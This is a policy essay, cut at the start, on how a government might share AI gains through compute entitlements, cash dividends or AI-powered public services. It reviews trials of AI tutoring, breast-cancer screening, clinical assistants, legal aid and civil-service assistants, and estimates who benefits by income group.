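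The 13-fold figure is an average, and prices fall fastest for the newest capabilities. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the $240 could shrink to between $3 and $51, depending on which model the tokens come from. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would leave $24 to $48. Prices also sometimes rise. Rents for H100 and similar chips rose by 15% to 30% in early 2026, and some Chinese cloud services raised prices by as much as 400% before others cut theirs in May.

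In the same month as his token proposal, Altman said that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold a year for five years, according to Fortune (2025). He had predicted, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, that computing power would be "the currency of the future". Tokens would make a bad currency, since at that rate anyone who saved them would lose over 90% of their value in a year.

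Tokens remain just as useful when their price falls. If a resident can translate 500 letters with her allowance this year, she can translate 500 next year. But a buyer who paid in advance, as with a long subscription contract, will have overpaid. If the state buys one year at a time, the same allowance for 10 million people costs $185 million in the second year, and the state can spend the other $2.2 billion on something else.

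A share of the industry's capacity avoids this problem because it grows with the industry. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity to run agents 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. But if the state buys a data centre once and never expands it, its share of computing capacity falls by more than 60% in a year of 2.6-fold growth. To keep its share constant, the state would have to buy enough new chips to grow at the same rate as the industry, or make companies hand over part of whatever they build.

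### When a claim should expire

An operator can't store computing capacity, because an hour in which a chip sits idle can't be used later. If residents can save their credit indefinitely, the operator must be ready for many of them to spend it at once. Suppose the state issues $20 of credit a month, and 5 million residents save theirs all year and spend it in December. They would demand $1.2 billion of computing in a month for which the state had budgeted $200 million.

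How strongly people are tempted to save their entitlement depends on whether it is set in tokens or dollars. A 13-fold annual fall in token prices is about 19% a month, so a fixed number of tokens worth $20 in January would sell for less than $11 in April. Holders would want to use or sell them quickly, and the state would hardly need an expiry date. Holders of dollar credit would gain by waiting, because the same $20 would buy almost twice as many tokens by April.

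Credit therefore needs an expiry date. A three-month limit would cap savings at $60 a person, or $600 million in total. A student who needs most of a year's allowance to finish a thesis could not save enough under that limit, so the operator could let people book a larger amount in advance for times when demand is low.

### The right to sell

A compute entitlement that people can sell amounts to a cash payment of uncertain size. If a resident has no use for AI and sells her $240 of tokens for $160, she would have been $80 better off with $240 in cash. The state could instead sell the capacity in bulk to the highest bidder and pay everyone an equal share of the proceeds.

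Altman favors tokens because he thinks people need a say in the future as well as an income. He told Von that he would not "just want like a check every month", and suggested that people might pool their tokens for an art project, but they could pool cash too. A claim on capacity is better than cash only if money can't buy enough computing. That can happen, because shortages of computing power can stop AI companies from serving all their customers, according to Axios. Guaranteed capacity would protect a small business in such a shortage, but the state could guarantee it without giving everyone tokens.

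A ban on sales makes the allowance's value depend on what each person can do with it. A programmer who already spends $2,000 a year on AI saves the full $240. A retired person who asks a free chatbot about recipes gains almost nothing. But the state saves money under a ban, because it only has to supply the tokens people use. If sales were legal, even people with no use for AI would claim their full allowance to sell it.

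A ban on resale would also be hard to enforce. A resident with spare tokens could run a stranger's work through her own account for a fee. The operator could detect this only by monitoring what people run, which is intrusive for a benefit meant to give them more independence.

### How a resale market would set the price

If many companies compete for residents' tokens, the price should be close to what the tokens are worth to those companies. With few buyers, it could be much lower. Suppose residents value a year's allowance at between $0 and $240, spread evenly across that range, and each resident sells if the price is higher than her valuation. Suppose also that the allowance is worth $200 to any buyer, somewhat less than the list price because it comes in small lots.

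A single buyer offering a price *p* makes 200 − *p* on each allowance and attracts a fraction *p*/240 of residents. So its profit is proportional to (200 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest at $100. If *n* equal buyers each choose how much to buy, the price is 200 × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Buyers | Price of a year's tokens | Residents who sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $133 | 5.6 million |
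| 4 | $160 | 6.7 million |
| Very many | $200 | 8.3 million |

The number of buyers depends mostly on where the tokens can be used. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the world market could easily absorb $2.4 billion of capacity a year if foreign companies could use it. Tokens that work only on one national service would have only a handful of domestic buyers. The service's operator might offer to buy them back, but it would save only the cost of running the chips, so it would probably offer little.

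Sellers can't count on getting the advertised price, even in a busy market. The H100 that rented for $2.74 an hour had a median advertised price of $3.53, 29% higher. A government could protect residents by promising to buy back any allowance at, say, $180, but the scheme would then be a cash dividend with the option of taking computing time instead.

### Claims on hardware and claims on tokens

If AI eventually does nearly all work, it matters a great deal whether people have a claim on the chips or on what the chips produce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model of the economy to compare policies for that future. Output, *Y*, comes from physical capital, *K*, which includes chips and robots, and cognitive work, *S*:

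***Y* = (*αK*^θ + (1 − *α*)*S*^θ)^(1/θ), with θ < 0**

A negative θ means that the two are poor substitutes, just as a taxi is a poor substitute for a driver. A similar formula describes how people and AI software together produce *S*. Human work is essential in that formula as long as AI is only a tool, but under full automation software can replace human work completely.

More of the income goes to whichever ingredient is scarcer. If *α* is ½ and θ is −1, physical capital's share of income is *S*/(*K* + *S*). With 100 units of each, that share is 50%. If software improves until *S* is 1,000 while *K* stays at 100, the share rises to 91%, and when *S* reaches 10,000 it is 99%. Physical capital is harder to add than software because someone has to build each machine, whereas anyone can copy good software onto another machine at almost no cost.

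In the model, AI software's share of income eventually falls to zero whether AI stays a tool, automates some tasks or automates everything. Under full automation, wages also shrink to a negligible share, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a tax on tokens would be the least effective way to reduce inequality in the long run, but could work better than a tax on capital in the short run because few people own AI companies. By the same reasoning, a right to the rental income from chips should hold its value longer than a right to a fixed number of tokens. Better software lets each chip produce more tokens, which makes each token cheaper and can make the chip more valuable.

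The result depends on strong assumptions:

- **Software keeps outgrowing hardware.** The paper also assumes that *K* and *S* grow at the same rate in the long run. If they did, the formula would hold capital's share constant somewhere below 100%.
- **Each ingredient earns roughly what it contributes.** A company with the only first-rate model could charge far more than its chips cost to run, and keep the difference as software income. The rapid fall in prices suggests that such advantages don't last long at present.
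- **Hardware stays scarce.** *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) treats computing power as a shortage that investment can resolve in about two decades, after which a claim on it might be worth little.
- **Owners keep their property.** The policy analysis assumes that AI does not take control of the economy.

A small country faces a further difficulty if foreigners own the chips, because the rental income then goes abroad. The model leaves out income that residents earn on investments in other countries. To receive that income, the country of 10 million would have to buy chips or shares in the companies that own them, which is a form of universal basic capital.

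Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to transfer such holdings, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many quickly sold theirs for very little. A compute entitlement could let people sell this year's capacity but not their right to next year's.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. This would tie people's income to hardware without requiring anyone to use or sell tokens. Companies would find the permit fee harder to avoid than a profit tax because they would pay it before building. The scheme would require international agreement on the cap, though, and a country that makes no chips would have few permits to sell.

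### Would an equal payment reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues state that an equal payment to everyone does not itself affect inequality, so only the tax that funds it does. Such a payment leaves the absolute gap between people unchanged, but it changes most measures of inequality that economists use, including the paper's own.

If two people with incomes of $10,000 and $90,000 each receive $10,000 from outside, their average income rises from $50,000 to $60,000. Each is still $40,000 away from the average, so the variance in dollars is unchanged. But the paper divides incomes by their average before it calculates the variance, and on that measure inequality falls from 0.64 (40²/50²) to 0.44 (40²/60²). The Gini coefficient, the most widely used measure, falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

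The error does not affect the comparison between hardware and software, but it could lead a government to undervalue equal grants of cash or saleable tokens. Still, in a country with an average income of $30,000, an extra $240 for everyone would reduce the paper's measure by only about 1.6%.

### What governments already give to firms and researchers

Governments already subsidise computing, mostly for companies and scientists who can explain what they need it for. In Shanghai, firms can apply for "compute vouchers" towards renting chips and "token vouchers" towards using AI models. Only registered organisations are eligible under the rules from 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), the city's economy and information commission. Applicants submit audited bills, and those who rent chips also list each job with its start and end times to the second. They promise to use everything they rent or buy for their own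 AI work, which in effect bans resale. Few households could meet these requirements, though a company with an accountant can.

Beijing E-Town, a district of Beijing, has a simpler system. In July 2026 it launched a platform that automatically checks a firm's credit record and takes the subsidy, up to 65%, off the firm's bill when it uses a model (Beijing E-Town, 2026). Even with the maximum subsidy, a firm pays 35 cents for each dollar of AI it uses, so it has a reason not to waste it.

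The nearest thing to a personal claim on compute is support for people who register as one-person companies. Shenzhen offers them vouchers for training and using models, according to 环球网. Other cities also support them. In Jiaxing, a firm can receive up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) a year towards computing, under 嘉兴市人民政府办公室's *嘉兴市支持人工智能OPC创新发展的若干措施（试行）* (2026). If a country copied this, many residents would probably register companies that exist only on paper.

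India's national AI programme pays up to 40% of the cost of renting chips for approved start-ups, researchers and students. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives computing time to researchers and teachers who apply with a project. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that public computing of this kind still lacks a theory of who should get it. Reviewers can judge whether a cancer project deserves 10,000 chip hours, but that method can't divide capacity among 10 million people with unrelated and mostly private purposes.

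Beijing's instant discount would be the easiest of these schemes to extend to residents, but the state would have to negotiate the price first. In the earlier example of a national contract, 2 million people pay $240 for a subscription, another 3 million would pay up to $90, and each user costs the supplier $30. A 65% discount on the list price lowers it to $84, so all 5 million buy, and the state pays $780 million. Residents gain $330 million, nearly all of it savings for people who already subscribed, while the supplier's profit rises by $630 million. Beijing's platform applies its subsidy on top of a discount for collective purchasing, so buyers keep more of the benefit.

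## Designing public services that run on AI

A government can also spend its windfall on AI for schools, clinics and advice centres. A pupil might get extra tutoring, or a tenant might learn in time that an eviction notice is invalid. Researchers have measured large gains in some services and none in others, and the results depend heavily on how staff and users use the software.

### Who receives the saving

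AI can make an existing service cheaper, improve it for the same money, or make a new service affordable, and different people gain in each case.

| What AI changes | Example | Who gains at first | Who else may gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same service, lower cost | Fewer scans need a second radiologist | The hospital, or staff with a lighter load | Taxpayers gain if the budget falls; the supplier gains if it raises its price |
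| Better service, same cost | Caseworkers give more accurate advice | Users | Taxpayers pay more if more people claim what they are owed |
| New service | A chatbot advises tenants who had no adviser | Users, if the advice is good | Taxpayers pay for it, and courts may get more cases |

Suppose a benefits office spends $100 million a year on staff, and AI lets them do the same work in 10% less time. That time is worth $10 million, but taxpayers save the money only if the office leaves posts unfilled. Claimants benefit instead if the office uses the time to decide claims faster, and staff benefit if their working day becomes less hectic.

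The software company can take a share too. If it charges $2 million, the office is $8 million better off. But if no competitor sells a similar product, the company could ask for nearly $10 million at renewal, and the office would still have no reason to refuse.

There is little evidence on how these gains are divided. OpenAI is paying the Centre for European Policy Studies to examine how AI productivity gains in Europe are split among workers, firms and regions, with results due in 2027.

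### The argument for universal basic services

Supporters of universal basic services argue that everyone needs certain things to take part in society, such as schooling, health care and legal protection. They want the state to guarantee these services because an equal cash payment may not buy them. They also point out that a free service is worth more to a poor household as a share of its income, but so is an equal cash payment, so this is no reason to prefer services to a dividend.

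The standard objection to providing services instead of cash is that people need different things. A pensioner without grandchildren gets nothing from school tutoring and would rather have $240. This is a good objection when people want different amounts of a service because their tastes differ, but it is much weaker when the differences come from bad luck.

Suppose one resident in 100 faces eviction each year, and a lawyer costs $2,400 per case. The state can pay for every case with $24 per resident. If it gives everyone $24 in cash instead, the money will cover only 1% of the lawyer's fee for a tenant who faces eviction. People could spend the $24 on legal insurance, but those who expected trouble with their landlord would be the most likely to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else.

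AI weakens the case for public provision wherever it makes help cheap. If software could handle an eviction case for $20, most tenants could pay for it themselves. The case remains strong for whatever stays expensive, which for now is mostly the time of teachers, clinicians and lawyers.

### AI tutoring with teachers in the room

The best-known trial of AI tutoring in a poor country took place in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week after-school programme for pupils of about 15. Twice a week, pairs of pupils shared a computer and practised English for 90 minutes with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot. Teachers supplied the opening prompt, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just hand out answers. They walked around the room and kept pupils on task, but did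 not teach.

A lottery decided which applicants got a place. Winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who missed out, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the ordinary end-of-year English exam, although it covered far more than the 12 sessions had.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with a year and a half of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. That comparison says as much about how little pupils learn in an ordinary year as about the programme. There are other reasons for caution:

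- Pupils without a place received no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of 18 more hours in a supervised room. De Simone and colleagues think the extra time explains little, because tutoring by people has small effects in large groups.
- Half of the comparison group and 36% of those offered places missed the final test. The gain remained after corrections for this.
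- One large school contributed much of the effect. Without it, the gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, falls from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16.
- Pupils who were already ahead gained more, as did those from better-off homes. For some of the poorest, the sessions were among their first experiences of using a computer.

The paper also predicts a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. This assumes that the gains measured over six weeks would continue at the same rate for 36, so ministries should not base budgets on it.

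### When a chatbot does the pupil's work

A trial in Turkey had a much less encouraging result. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some high-school pupils practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other gave hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions. A comparison group had neither.

| Version | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
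|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 127% higher | About the same |

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot used it as a crutch, which harmed their learning. A version that gave hints prevented this harm but produced no measurable gain in the exam. A ministry that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions very successful.

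An unrestricted chatbot sometimes helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Neither test allowed AI. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9% had it do the work for them, and the essays they wrote a week later were no better than those of students who had been denied AI.

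The students' incentives may partly explain the difference from the results in Turkey. The Americans knew their pay depended on how well they did, so they had a reason to learn, while a teenager with a page of exercises may just want to finish it.

### AI tutors compared with human tutors

Motivated adults seem to learn as much from software alone as from a person. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. AI tutoring was statistically equivalent to tutoring by human experts. One of the AI tutors cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

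The evidence for children comes mostly from settings with an adult present. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tested a tutoring model with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked the messages it drafted. Pupils tutored this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only a human tutor. The trial was small, and Google makes the model.

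In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and found that AI tutors can help, depending on how the lessons are structured and how engaged the learner is. They found much less evidence on whether people remember what they learned or can apply it to something new.

### What $2.4 billion buys in tutoring

De Simone and colleagues estimate that running the Nigerian programme for four school terms would cost $124 per pupil. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for 19 million pupils, far more than the 1.2 million that a country of 10 million residents might have. But the programme would probably cost more per pupil in most countries that have a windfall to share, because their teachers will earn far more than those in Benin City.

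The table assumes that staff cost $48 an hour and each pupil gets 100 hours a year. An ordinary tutor teaches two pupils at a time, while a teacher in the AI programme supervises 30.

| | Ordinary tutoring | AI tutoring with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per pupil | $2,400 | $160 |
| Computer, internet and software | $0 | $120 |
| Total per pupil | $2,400 | $280 |
| Pupils reached | 1 million | All 1.2 million |
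| Total cost | $2.4 billion | $336 million |
| Cash left per resident | $0 | $206 |

Ordinary tutoring has a better-established record in rich countries than AI tutoring. According to De Simone and colleagues, recent American trials of intensive personal tutoring found benefits of $2.40 to $8 for each dollar spent, or $5,760 to $19,200 for a pupil who receives $2,400 of tutoring. AI tutoring costs 12% as much, so it would match this return per dollar if it produced 12% of the benefit.

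The programme would be one of the best uses of the windfall if it matched Nigeria's result, but if it matched Turkey's, the country would spend $336 million a year for no benefit. A trial with 20,000 pupils would cost at most $5.6 million and could settle which result to expect. Unlike the Nigerian trial, it should include a group that gets the same extra hours with a teacher but no AI.

Cheaper AI would barely reduce the bill. At the lowest cost in *StudentBench*, the software for a ten-point gain costs about five cents per person, so almost all of the $280 pays for teachers, computers and internet access.

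### Health care

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is the clearest case of AI making a service both cheaper and better. Two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which AI sent each scan to one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious areas.

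In a breast cancer trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out a substantial increase, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do.

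Other services may appear to improve while patients fare no better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. The software read the officer's notes during the visit and raised an alert if something looked wrong. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, treatment failure was less likely with the assistant, but the difference could have been due to chance.

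The assistant did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers recorded. Patients may have gained so little partly because officers often ignored its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe or mostly safe. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

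Even so, the assistant might pay for itself. It cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then sent the doctor a summary. This cut the average consultation from 4.41 minutes to 3.14, whether or not staff helped patients use the chatbot. The saving was about 24% after counting the time doctors spent reading the summaries.

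The hospitals appear to have used the time saved for more appointments. Participating doctors saw 15.3% more patients per shift than similar colleagues, although this comparison was not randomised. Patients still waited about 34 minutes. They also spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which was longer than the time it cut from their consultation, but they found it easier to talk to the doctor afterwards.

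Patients who rely on a chatbot alone may get little from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. Chatbots that received the full description named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Some users left out important symptoms, and others ignored correct suggestions.

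The chatbots in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A health ministry should still test a medical chatbot on ordinary people before it opens a service, because the chatbots' scores on medical exam questions in the study did not predict how well people would do when using the chatbots.

### Legal help and benefits advice

AI can help advisers cope with complicated rules. The Digital Government Hub describes a chatbot for American caseworkers who deal with programmes such as Medicaid and food benefits. In a randomised trial, it improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. But in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers used it less as time went on.

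More accurate advice can raise public spending, because people find out about benefits they had been missing. If the law entitles them to the money, the service is working as intended, even though a finance ministry might record the extra spending as a cost.

The evidence from legal aid is weaker. In a field study described in *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025), 91 legal aid professionals used AI tools for a month. Law360 reports that 90% said they had become more productive, though only a quarter reported a medium or high gain. These gains are self-reported, and the number of extra clients helped would be better evidence. Chien and Kim expect a bigger increase in coverage from tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public.

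People are already using general chatbots to go to court without a lawyer. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. Other things changed over those years, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

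Easier filing has not clearly helped people who represent themselves in court to win. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites research that found little effect on outcomes, and other data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. If so, plaintiffs gain little, while courts and defendants have more documents to handle. A government that pays for a legal chatbot should account for that extra work.

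Two trials under way should provide better evidence. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing a British housing-advice chatbot that can also draft letters to landlords and councils. It will measure whether councils owe homelessness help to fewer people as a result, which matters far more than usage or user satisfaction. In Los Angeles, researchers at Stanford University (2026) are running a randomised trial with tenants who face court without a lawyer.

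### Assistants for civil servants

Governments often justify buying AI by the staff time it saves. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 officials received an AI assistant built into their email and office software, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports an estimated saving of 56 minutes a day from a separate trial, which gave coding assistants to more than 1,000 technical staff.

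The estimate of time saved by office staff is smaller when researchers add a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Even this could be too high, because many users had volunteered and may have been keener on AI than their colleagues, and everyone estimated their own time.

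*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that they had improved productivity. Staff kept diaries of the tasks they did with the AI assistant, and the evaluators subtracted time spent on unusable drafts, or on tasks people took on only because they had the tool, from the savings. Colleagues without the assistant had noticed no improvement either. The pilot lasted three months and the evaluators interviewed only a handful of those colleagues, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

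Both results can be true, because saving time is different from producing more. Nineteen minutes is 4.3% of a 7.4-hour working day. For 10,000 officials who each cost $60,000 a year, that time would be worth about $26 million a year. But the department still pays the same salaries, plus the licence fees.

In an AI trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, users said they spent the time they saved on project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. Some of that work may eventually help the public, but the most visible benefit so far has gone to staff, who reported higher job satisfaction. The trial left out job centres, where saving 19 minutes a day could have let staff see one more claimant.

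### Turning a saving into a visible benefit

A minister who announces that AI will save millions should be able to say who will get the money. Four steps make that possible:

1. Before anyone installs the software, record what the service costs, how long people wait and how well it works. The British evaluation that found a 19-minute saving had no such baseline, so it had to rely on what staff remembered.
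2. Run a randomised trial that measures results for users. Pupils should take their tests without AI, and advice services should track whether people keep their homes or receive the right benefits.
3. Publish the net saving after paying for software, training and the time staff spend checking its output. An auditor outside the department should confirm it.
4. Decide before the trial where any saving will go. Otherwise each department will find a use for it before residents notice that it exists.

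Suppose, for example, that the country of 10 million screens 600,000 women a year for breast cancer. Each scan is read twice at $10 a reading, for a total of $12 million. If AI reduces the number of readings by 44%, as it did in Sweden, the country saves $5.3 million. At $2 a scan, the software would cost $1.2 million, leaving a net saving of $4.1 million.

The saving would come to 41 cents per resident if paid out as a dividend. The same money could buy about 20,000 extra MRI scans at $200 each, which patients on a waiting list would notice. The health ministry could promise to spend the saving on scans until nobody waits longer than four weeks, and pay the rest into the dividend.

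Staff also need a promise from the ministry, because radiologists who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to help it succeed. The ministry could commit to cutting posts only as people retire, or to using the hours AI saves for other scans.

The ministry should also agree a renewal price with the supplier before it publishes the results. Once the supplier knows that AI saves $5.3 million on 600,000 scans, it can work out that the ministry would break even at $8.80 a scan, more than four times the current price.

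## Working out who gains

When a government spends $240 on each resident, some residents get far less than $240 in value. To work out who gains from a proposal, a finance ministry has to estimate how much of the benefit each income group uses and what that use is worth to that group.

Gethin (2023), in *Revisiting Global Poverty Reduction*, does this for public services around the world, with a formula that also suits AI benefits:

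**Value to a person = *G* × *γ* × *θ***

*G* is what the state spends on the service, and *γ* is the share of that spending that goes to that person. Gethin uses *θ* for how efficiently the state runs the service, but for an AI benefit it can stand for the value the person gets per dollar. With an equal cash dividend, *γ* is the same for everyone and *θ* is 1. For every other form of benefit, the ministry needs evidence on both *γ* and *θ*.

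### When a benefit narrows the gap

Computing time or tutoring that is worth the same to everyone narrows the relative gap between rich and poor, just as an equal cash payment does. If the benefit is worth more to richer people, it still narrows the gap as long as its value is a smaller share of their income than of poorer people's, and it widens the gap if that share is larger. Suppose one person earns $12,000 and another $75,000. A benefit worth $100 to the poorer person and $400 to the richer one narrows the gap slightly, because it adds 0.83% to the first income and 0.53% to the second. It would widen the gap only if the richer person valued it at more than $625.

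A benefit can therefore give rich people four times as many dollars as poor people and still count as reducing inequality. Since the government could have paid everyone an equal cash dividend instead, a better test is whether poor people gain more from the benefit than they would from the dividend.

### How much schools and hospitals redistribute

Economists have measured the effect of existing public services by adding their cost to household incomes. An OECD study, *The Impact of Publicly Provided Services on the Distribution of Resources*, did this for education, health care, social housing, childcare and care for the elderly. In a typical member country, adding these services raised average household income from about $22,000 to nearly $28,000 and reduced inequality by a fifth to a third, depending on the measure. Those figures are from the 2000s, but Christl, De Poli and Köppl-Turyna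 (2025), in *An extended view on inequality and redistribution in the European Union*, also found lower inequality in every country they analysed after counting health care, education and value-added tax.

Equal cash payments would have reduced inequality by about as much. Giving everyone the same sum multiplies the Gini coefficient by the old average income divided by the new one. Here average income rises from 22,000 to 28,000, so the Gini coefficient falls by 21%, near the bottom of the OECD's range. Most of the effect therefore comes from spreading a large sum fairly evenly.

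Public services benefit poor people more than giving everyone an equal share of the money in cash only when poor people use more than their share of the services. In *Who benefits from public services*, Gethin (2026) finds that the poorest half of the population receives 45% to 50% of spending on public education in most countries, and a similar share of health care spending on average. The poorest half receives 64% of social assistance, which is mostly cash for poor households, though the figure ranges from 16% in Haiti to 92% in Peru. In South Africa, the poorest half uses 60% of public education and 50% of health care.

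An equal dividend gives the poorest half 50% of the money, so a service is worth more to them than the dividend if their share of the spending, multiplied by recipient value, is more than 0.5.

| Share of spending that reaches the poorest half | Recipient value needed to match equal cash |
|---|---|
| 45%, the low end for education | 1.11 |
| 50%, the same as an equal dividend | 1.00 |
| 60%, as in South African schools | 0.83 |
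| 64%, as in average social assistance | 0.78 |

Over a long period, public services have still made a large difference to poor people. Gethin estimates that, before taxes and benefits, the share of the world's population living on less than $2.15 a day fell by 43% between 1980 and 2019. The fall is 50% after counting taxes and cash transfers, and 63% after also counting public services. Cash transfers did less partly because governments spent less on them. They make up under a tenth of public spending worldwide, a share that has hardly grown since 1980.

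*Money or Kindergarten*, another OECD study, found that cash benefits and services such as childcare each make up 7% to 8% of the income of families with young children. It also found that both redistribute income, and that the cash benefits reduce child poverty by a third.

### Valuing a service at its cost or by its benefit

All these estimates value a free service at what the state paid for it, which can be misleading. If a school spends twice as much on the same lesson, its pupils' families appear to receive twice as much. AI could cause the opposite error. If it cuts the cost of a medical consultation from $100 to $60 and the treatment is just as good, the patient appears to be $40 poorer.

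If statisticians count public health care as income when people use it, a patient who has a $20,000 operation appears $20,000 richer than a healthy neighbour with the same cash income, although he is no better off. They can avoid this by treating the care as insurance that is worth the same to everyone of a similar age and risk.

Gethin tested how much the cost method matters by lowering the value of services in countries whose test scores or death rates were poor for what they spent. This adjustment reduced the value of services by about 40% in low-income countries and 15% in high-income ones, but the estimated fall in world poverty only shrank from 63% to 60%. That is good evidence that the long-run trend is real, although the adjustment measures the quality of services rather than what users would give up to have them.

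Researchers can estimate a service's value to its users by asking them, watching what they buy, or measuring what the service does for them, and Gethin points out that these methods often produce different estimates. In surveys in France, Germany, the United States and the Indian state of Bihar, majorities preferred spending on education and health to cash. What people buy usually suggests a lower value, but a poor family may buy little schooling because it can't borrow or doesn't know how much the schooling would help. A review that measured the results of 133 American policies found the best returns in health care and education for poor children, whose higher earnings later repaid the cost.

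The estimated reduction in inequality can disappear under a different valuation method. A Danish study that Gethin cites used house prices to infer what parents would pay for better schools, and found that rich and poor families would give up a similar fraction of their incomes. By that measure, *v*(*y*)/*y* is constant, so improving every school equally would leave relative inequality unchanged. But a richer family can offer more for the same school simply because it has more money, so its higher offer doesn't show that its child learns more. A ministry should therefore report gains both in dollars and as a share of income.

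### Who uses AI

Richer people are more likely to use AI, but the gap is smaller than the gap in incomes. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of those on lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 49% on middle incomes and 66% on upper incomes. The age gap was wider, with 66% of adults under 30 using chatbots but only 23% of those aged 65 and over. Spending a dividend on free AI access would therefore move money from older people to younger ones.

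Use of generative AI at work depends heavily on education. A Federal Reserve survey in October 2025 found that one in four workers used it in their jobs, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. People with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to do so as those with only a high-school diploma.

The chatbot figures allow an estimate of *γ*. Suppose 30% of adults have lower incomes, 50% middle incomes and 20% upper incomes. At the American rates, the poorest half would include about 44% of all users, nearly the same as its share of education spending. If the state spent the same amount on each user, each dollar spent on poorer users would have to be worth $1.14 to them to match equal cash payments.

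Counting users probably overstates the poorer half's share, because people who use AI at work all day consume far more than people who ask it an occasional question. A benefit that pays for unlimited use would go mostly to heavy users. *Luxury for All* (Labrousse and Perdereau, 2026) models public services as luxuries, meaning that people's consumption of them rises faster than their income. If spending on AI follows that pattern and each user values access at its market price, providing access would widen the gap between richer and poorer people. The likelihood of using a chatbot does not follow that pattern, since upper-income Americans are only 1.6 times as likely to use one as lower-income Americans.

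### What users would want for giving AI up

In a 2025 newspaper article, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users would want to be paid $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. They estimated the total value for the country at $97 billion a year. Users keep most of this value, because many of them pay nothing and the rest pay much less than the tools are worth to them.

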